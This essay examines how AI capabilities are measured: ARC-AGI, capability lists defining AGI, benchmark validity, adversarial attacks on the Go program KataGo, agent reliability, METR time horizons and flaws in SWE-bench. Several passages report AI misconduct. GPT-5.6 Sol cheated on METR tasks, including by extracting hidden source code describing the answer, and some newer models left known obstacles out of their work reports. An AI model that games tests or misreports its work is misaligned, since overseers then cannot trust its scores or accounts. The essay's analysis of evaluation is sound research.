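Chollet designed his tests so that developers couldn't get a high score just by training on more data, but they may have found a way. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the ones that worked. Even if none of these puzzles appears in the test, a model that has practiced enough on the same kind has little left to learn when it takes the test.

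The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that it had seen ARC-AGI data in training, but it doesn't show how much the data helped.

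For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. That makes training on the public games less useful, but developers can still train models on games in general. Anthropic built Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, but his results can't establish what Anthropic trained on.

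Practice of this kind is legitimate, and people also get better at puzzles by doing them. But Chollet's definition requires testers to account for experience, while ARC-AGI scores measure only what a model does during the test. A higher score can therefore mean that a model learns better or that it had more practice beforehand, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### A moving target

The foundation has released a new version each time models were mastering the old one, and by December it was working on a fourth. Critics could fairly object that this keeps changing the standard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". If mastering one test only leads to another, no result in the series can refute the claim that machines still lack general intelligence.

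The designers also choose tasks that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI". That choice partly explains the scores below 1% in March, which showed that such tasks existed, not that machines had less than 1% of a person's ability to learn. For the same reason, the climb to 62.7% probably overstates how much that ability grew.

A gap between average scores on two tests can't show that they measure unrelated abilities, because the tests can differ greatly in difficulty and still rank models in the same order. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reads too much into an early failure when it takes models' scores of over 90% on many parts of MMLU, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, as proof that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are "orthogonal". Within months, leading models scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as well.

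However, the designers started replacing each test before systems had solved it. They began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when ARC-AGI-1 was far from solved. They released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, and the best competition entry that year scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The replacements also fixed faults, such as tasks that brute force could solve. A system that masters ARC-AGI-2 keeps that result even after a new test replaces it. Popper would accept a changed test as long as everyone treats the claim it tests as a new one.

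Replacing the tests is sound science when the claims are about particular versions. "This model matches the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3" can be proved false, and it was for every model tested in March. The broader claim behind the series is that there is some kind of task that people learn easily and machines don't. A new version can confirm this, but a machine that masters one version doesn't refute it, because another such task may exist. The foundation could make the broader claim testable by announcing when it would consider the gap closed, for example if its designers search for a year and find no such task.

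ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may change what the benchmark measures in another way. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can create new ideas. Untrained people solved the earlier puzzles and games in minutes, but they may not be able to invent something on request. If they can't, the fourth version will need a different human standard from the first three.

### A different list of capabilities

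A test of the ability to learn still needs a list of capabilities, but the list names learning abilities instead of skills. The foundation has published two versions of that list. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* gave exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as the new capabilities that the games would require. By April the list was exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The omission of memory matters because Astra's two scores differ mainly in how much of its earlier thinking the model could keep. Someone who thinks that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence will prefer the 62.7% score, while someone who regards memory as ordinary equipment will prefer the 99.9%.

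The list also does not cover paid work, which OpenAI uses to define AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra and that the two game scores do not show whether the model meets OpenAI's own definition.

Even an ability on the list may not carry over to other settings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter on games in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the model had great trouble working out what its users wanted. He relied on his own impressions and other users' reports, but his finding is consistent with the scores. Players know they have the right goal when they advance to the next level, while a user may not discover that the model misunderstood a request until they read the finished work.

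## How are capability sets named in practice, and what do the lists leave out?

People have listed capabilities to settle a bet, resolve forecasting questions, define AGI and help testers. The lists differ in who chose the items, how the items are weighted and what result would count as failure. On every list, a system could get better or worse in some way without changing its score.

### Ten tasks and $20,000

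The ten tasks that Marcus held up against the singularity claims come from a bet of 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is 10 in 11, or about 91%. (Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner gains only the choice of charity.)

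| Task | What judges can check | What depends on taste or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film | Answers about plot and characters | Knowing when to laugh |
| 2. Read a new novel | Answers about plot and characters | Insight beyond the literal text |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | No unsupported facts | Engaging, and as good as those in the *New York Times* |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Whether it solves new puzzles in the game | What counts as the basics, and as "almost any" |
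| 5. Write legal briefs | No invented cases | Cogent and persuasive |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Length, and any bugs that turn up | How much testing is enough |
| 7. Write books with little or no human help | How much people helped | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| 8. Write screenplays with little or no human help | How much people helped | Good enough for an Oscar |
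| 9. Make scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Whether the result holds up | Good enough for a Nobel Prize |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form software can verify | Whether the software accepts them | Which proofs to use |

The tenth task is the most precise, and it was made more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original version. The proposed test now uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with proofs that rely on results that are already in formal libraries or could easily be added to them. The system must convert all 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of passing.

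Taste matters most in judging the books, screenplays and discoveries. Brundage is allowed only two failures, so he needs a success in at least one of these three. One reader commented that these tasks are close to superintelligence, since very few people could do them. A panel that both men accept will decide, which may take months, though Nobel committees have sometimes taken decades to recognise a discovery.

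Marcus had proposed the tasks in earlier essays, and the two men left out physical ones, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots could therefore improve greatly without affecting the bet. A system could also go from hopeless to nearly good enough at every task without affecting it, because each task counts as one or zero. Differences in cost don't count either, as long as each task takes less than roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

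In July 2026, Marcus counted no more than two tasks that current AI could do, but he didn't say which two, so anyone who disagrees has to reassess every task on the list. The fourth task would be a good place to start because, two months after his count, GPT-6 Astra matched the human baseline on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although those are much simpler than most commercial video games.

In January 2025, 54 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Yet forecasters there also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would do the mathematical proofs. They seem to have doubted the deadline or the hardest tasks more than the list as a whole.

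### Four tests, one of them a video game

Metaculus also asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and its question has four criteria. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote that AI had reportedly met three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026):

- GPT-4.5 had passed a weak form of the Turing test, in which a program chats well enough to pass for a person, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Prize;
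- GPT-3 had passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program knows what a pronoun refers to;
- GPT-4 had reached the 75% mark on the SAT, an exam for American college applicants;
- no model had yet met the fourth criterion, which involves a classic Atari video game.

This is a second-hand report of a social media post, so it is only a rough guide. According to its headline, GPT-4.5 is approaching the milestone, but in the tally that model passed only one of the tests. Three narrow successes by three models don't show that any one of them is general.

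The Winograd test shows how a criterion for machine intelligence can become outdated. In "The lorry couldn't go under the bridge because it was too tall", "it" means the lorry, but if the last word is "low", "it" means the bridge. Researchers expected a machine to need common sense to get such sentences right. GPT-3, released in 2020, reportedly passed, but few people would call it generally intelligent.

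The question requires all four results, so the last one now decides the date. AI could improve enormously at mathematics, coding and conversation without changing the answer, and then a modest improvement at one old game could settle the question. The bet is less strict, since Brundage can still win if a system fails two tasks.

### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop the theory, and Marcus. Each domain is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

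| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
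| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain on this list, and on every smaller item within the domains, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect the size of the improvement, which is 30 points if the domains count equally, 70 if only on-the-spot reasoning counts, and zero if only long-term memory and speed count.

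The abilities within each domain also have weights. Planning counts for 1% of the total, half as much as calculus and the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. A system could lose all ability to plan and drop by only one point, even though that loss would matter a great deal to a haulage company.

The list includes calculus partly because of when it was written, and a well-educated adult from 1700 would have written a different one. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that tests of general intelligence reflect current cultural values. Hardly anyone a few centuries ago could do what teenagers now do in a calculus class, but he doesn't think this makes the teenagers more intelligent. People have accumulated knowledge since then, and they spend less time learning to grow food.

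Even lists based on the same theory can differ. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from the theory but keeps only five broad domains, including sensory and motor ability, and scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1.

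The critics have mostly objected to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed, which earns it nine points, and 0% on long-term memory storage. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain makes up for a complete absence of ability in another.

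The geometric mean is a stricter average, but it would create a different problem. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, which is better than either average.

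Some improvements don't show up even in the ten scores. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solves open research problems can't score higher. This cap is reasonable for a definition of human-level AI, but it makes the scale poorly suited to claims about superintelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples, but leaves the choice of test questions and the grading to its users. Testers can therefore switch to better questions as they become available, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for one fixed exam. However, two graders can give the same model different scores. In August 2026 the paper's website still showed results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

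### Rating the tasks as well as the machines

A benchmark score says little about any particular question. The model DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics contest, but that figure doesn't tell anyone which problems it will get wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore rate the questions too. Their method has three steps:

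1. A language model follows written rules to rate how much a question demands on each of 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to "5+".
2. Testers give the rated questions to an AI system and work out its ability on each scale from how its success falls as the demands rise.
3. They compare the system's abilities with the demands of a new question and predict whether it will succeed.

If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system should fail, because its ability of 2 on the second scale is below the demand of 4. A correct answer would count against the prediction.

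Eleven of the scales cover mental capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because testers can make an exam harder by adding work, without making it more advanced. For example, a system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

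Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. Many of the benchmarks did not measure what their designers claimed. Some had too few questions at certain levels of the ability they were meant to test, and others also required abilities they weren't meant to test. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the other methods in the study, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

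The researchers adapted an earlier list of capabilities and dropped hearing because they were testing language models. They also consider working memory and processing speed, which make up a fifth of the Hendrycks total, not very informative about AI systems. Without those two domains, GPT-5 would score 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and GPT-4 would score 27.5%. Readers can therefore see how this disagreement about what belongs on the list affects the scores.

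This method doesn't combine its scales into a total, so nobody has to weight them against each other. It can still miss an ability that none of the 18 scales covers. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the rules put everything from level 5 upwards in one category, so somebody would have to divide that category before the method could distinguish between the hardest tasks.

### Ten faculties and no total

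*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework has no overall score, although one of its co-authors, Shane Legg, proposed a single formula for intelligence with Hutter in 2007.

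Under the proposal, AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would complete private tasks for each faculty. An independent auditor would receive the tasks and results. A system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. A system that scores below the human median on any faculty would have a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work.

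Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be. Even then, about nine people in ten would have a significant weakness by this standard, so it is a demanding definition of matching a typical person.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet scored a real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To score each faculty, testers have to combine results from several tasks, so they still choose weights, though over a narrower range of tasks.

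The framework leaves out response speed and a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. A new model could outperform its predecessor on all ten faculties and still be more reckless. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests for such tendencies and for the particular work a customer wants done.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a system as people use it, with its built-in tools, because they care about what it achieves, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of these aids as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread an enormous transcript each time. The first approach better predicts what a customer will get, but the second is better for finding out what will go wrong when the transcript becomes too long.

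### Do the tests match their names?

An entry such as "reasoning" on a list of capabilities is of little use unless the test behind it measures reasoning. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews how the makers of language-model benchmarks handle construct validity.

The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

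Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a third included a comparison with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

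These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also doesn't cover anything since 2024. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, so the figures are better evidence of researchers' habits than of the quality of their tests.

One of the review's examples is AIME, which bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do very well on AIME and still struggle with the larger numbers that turn up elsewhere. Its score would support a claim about AIME-style problems but not one about mathematics in general.

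Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, stating what the definition excludes, and measuring the ability's parts separately. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 61.2% were for abilities with several parts. Giving such an ability a single score requires choosing how to weight its parts, as it does for intelligence.

### Generality instead of intelligence

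Some researchers would rather stop measuring intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. *Generality* is the assumption that a system should do well on a broad range of tasks, *stability* that some fixed set of tasks is the right one, and *realism* that a hidden quantity called intelligence explains the results. They keep generality and reject the other two. They define the generality of a model M as

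E_G(M) = the average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q,

where f_M(t) is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task.

Giving up realism makes sense for testing, because we can record that a model passed without believing in a hidden quantity. But choosing Q means choosing how much weight each task gets, so system A from the earlier example is more general than system B if planning tasks are likely enough under Q.

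In a thought experiment by Dhar and colleagues, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well at them. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and that robot fails at polo. Dhar and colleagues take this as support for generality without a fixed list. But the first engineer's robot did well because polo was on its list, and the example gives no evidence of how it would do at water polo.

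They also propose a second measure, which takes account of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty, weighted by success. The spread S and the generality Γ are

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1/S.

The idea is that a general system solves nearly all the easier tasks before it starts to fail, while a specialised one has scattered successes. But if a system solves every task up to difficulty a and none beyond it, then S² = a³/12, so Γ falls as a rises. A system that stops at difficulty 2 has a Γ of about 1.22, and one that stops at difficulty 4 has a Γ of about 0.43. The second system counts as less general even though it can do everything the first can and more. Γ may help to describe how even a system's abilities are, but it can't show by itself that a system has improved.

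Dhar and colleagues argue against intelligence tests by showing that models' results on ARC-AGI differ from their results on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. This evidence is weak, because people may prefer an answer for its tone. Their better argument is that two models with the same average can fail on completely different tasks, but this also applies to the average they call generality.

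### Is every list arbitrary?

Someone could object that all these lists are arbitrary. Marcus chose his ten tasks, two groups got different domains from the same theory, and Zhou and colleagues reject two domains that Hendrycks and colleagues include. Nobody has found a neutral way to choose between the lists.

When people publish a list, others can dispute each item and see how much it matters. For example, the claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by 30 points hardly depends on any single domain, because removing any one of the ten and rescaling the rest gives a gain of between 26 and 33 points. The claim that a system has reached AGI depends on every domain, since failing in one is enough to refute it, so its defenders have to justify the list much more carefully.

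Adding an item to the list takes more work than removing one, because someone has to test the systems on it. A critic who thinks cooking belongs on the list can't work out the new result from the old scores, but can at least say which test is missing, and the developer can run it.

These disputes can also improve a list. Marcus and Brundage had written down the mathematics task in the bet, so Litt could raise concerns about it, and those concerns led to a clearer test with 20 papers and a pass mark.

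## How would anyone notice that a claimed capability fails?

Once a capability is on a list, somebody still has to notice when a system fails at it, and an average score can hide the failure. Suppose two releases of a model each solve 80 of 100 tasks. They might solve the same 80. But the new release might also solve all 20 tasks that the old one failed and fail 20 that the old one solved. The averages are then equal although the releases disagree on 40 tasks. A paired comparison, which matches the results task by task, reveals this:

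| | New release solves | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release solves | 60 | 20 |
| Old release fails | 20 | 0 |

The average can even rise while a system loses abilities. If the new release gains 20 tasks and loses 15, its score goes from 80 to 85, just as it would if it gained five and lost none. Comparing the results task by task also helps to judge whether the rise was luck. If the two releases were equally good, each task on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would then happen about half the time, but five gains without a loss (or the reverse) only about 6% of the time. The five-point rise is therefore much better evidence of progress when the new release loses no tasks.

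Some of the disagreement is noise. If testers run a system twice and it solves each task 80% of the time, the two runs will differ on 32 tasks out of 100, on average. Testers should therefore run both releases several times, and count an ability as lost only if the new release repeatedly fails tasks that the old one reliably solved.

New releases do get worse at some things. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

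A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A system that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 100 independent trials in a row. That chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 100 clean trials is still about 3%. A haulage company that plans 1,000 routes a day could be getting 30 bad ones a day. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so it takes roughly 3,000 of them to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000.

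This calculation assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the situations in which the system will be used. It doesn't apply when someone deliberately looks for situations in which the system fails.

### A weak player that beat KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and it played far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent, or adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the values inside the network.

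An early adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a new adversary against the repaired program. It learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

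KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions before each move. More searching helped it against the new adversary, but not enough. These results are for KataGo without the passing rule:

| Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo was already much stronger than the best Go professionals when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

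The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. But it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, so the three form a circle like the circular majorities on benchmarks. No single rating of playing strength could have predicted all three results.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. These wins refute the claim that no human can beat KataGo, but not the claim that it beats the best professionals when they play normally, which is probably what most people meant by calling it superhuman.

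Go enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network, which searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

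Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. The other was a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's usual design caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

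| Repair | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice against the trick, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice against the trick, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show which repair was best. All of them won with variants of the ring trick, which a novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation.

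The repairs did make attacks harder. Another new adversary beat the program from the nine-round arms race in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. But a tester who only replayed the original attack in 2023 would have concluded the problem was solved. Testing a repair therefore requires searching for weaknesses again.

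### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Systems also fail when nobody is trying to beat them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary failures in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests.

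They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, changed details such as the format of dates, and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. After each task the agent had to rate its confidence in its answer. From the results they calculated 12 measures of four things:

- consistency, whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost;
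- robustness, how much accuracy survives rewording, format changes and faulty tools;
- predictability, whether the agent's confidence matches its success;
- safety, how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average can hide a rare disaster.

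Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. That improvement was moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Newer models' average confidence matched their average success more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

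Reliability has therefore lagged behind accuracy on these measures, but the measure of consistent outcomes needs careful reading. If a model succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

A model that succeeds on all five attempts at a task gets a consistency score of 1, and so does a model that fails all five. One that succeeds four times scores only 0.36. A model that improved from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five would be far more useful but score much lower on consistency. The measure separates consistency from accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, so flat consistency while accuracy rises doesn't mean that users are no better off.

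For many purposes it is simpler to ask how often a model gets a task right every time. OpenAI now publishes this figure for at least one test. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt. A reader who saw only the 91% might guess that the model got far fewer than 37.5% of the questions wrong at least once.

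### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports what is probably the best-known measure with a success rate built in. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets the number:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead.
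2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

In a simple version of the curve, a model's chance of completing a task that takes people t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. With h = 2 and b = 1, the model succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A company that can't tolerate a failure in every five attempts would need a shorter horizon still, but METR doesn't publish one for 99%. It would take many more very short tasks to measure, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

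GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but this doesn't mean it had an even chance of success on each task of about that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people.

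A bad result could refute a claim about the horizon, because METR names the kind of task, the human standard and the success rate. The horizon is less useful once models can do nearly every task in the collection. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. With b = 1, the curve would give the model a 50% horizon of 64 hours, although nobody had tested it on a task that long. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until mid-2026.

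That summer a model reached the limit and also cheated. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

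| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which suits a customer who wants the work done as specified. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate what Sol can do. Leaving the attempts out avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

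METR published its next results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). The new collection has much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the report, the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

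Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had already warned that its earlier tasks were cleaner than most paid work, because software could check the answers. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's own records of real research work show a horizon at 80% success that grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. METR's trend and this slower growth can both be accurate, because they concern different tasks.

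### When the test is wrong

A model may fail a test because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding, consists of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code to fix it. Hidden tests, which the software's programmers wrote for their own fix, then check whether the change works.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair failed if it used another name. Other tests checked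 for repairs that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of the 82 had a fair solution, the most a model could fairly score was 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The apparent slowdown in coding progress may have come from models approaching the limit of the test.

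The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced parts of problems or of the original fixes. The benchmark's faults therefore both lowered and raised scores, so correcting for only one kind would not reveal a model's true ability.

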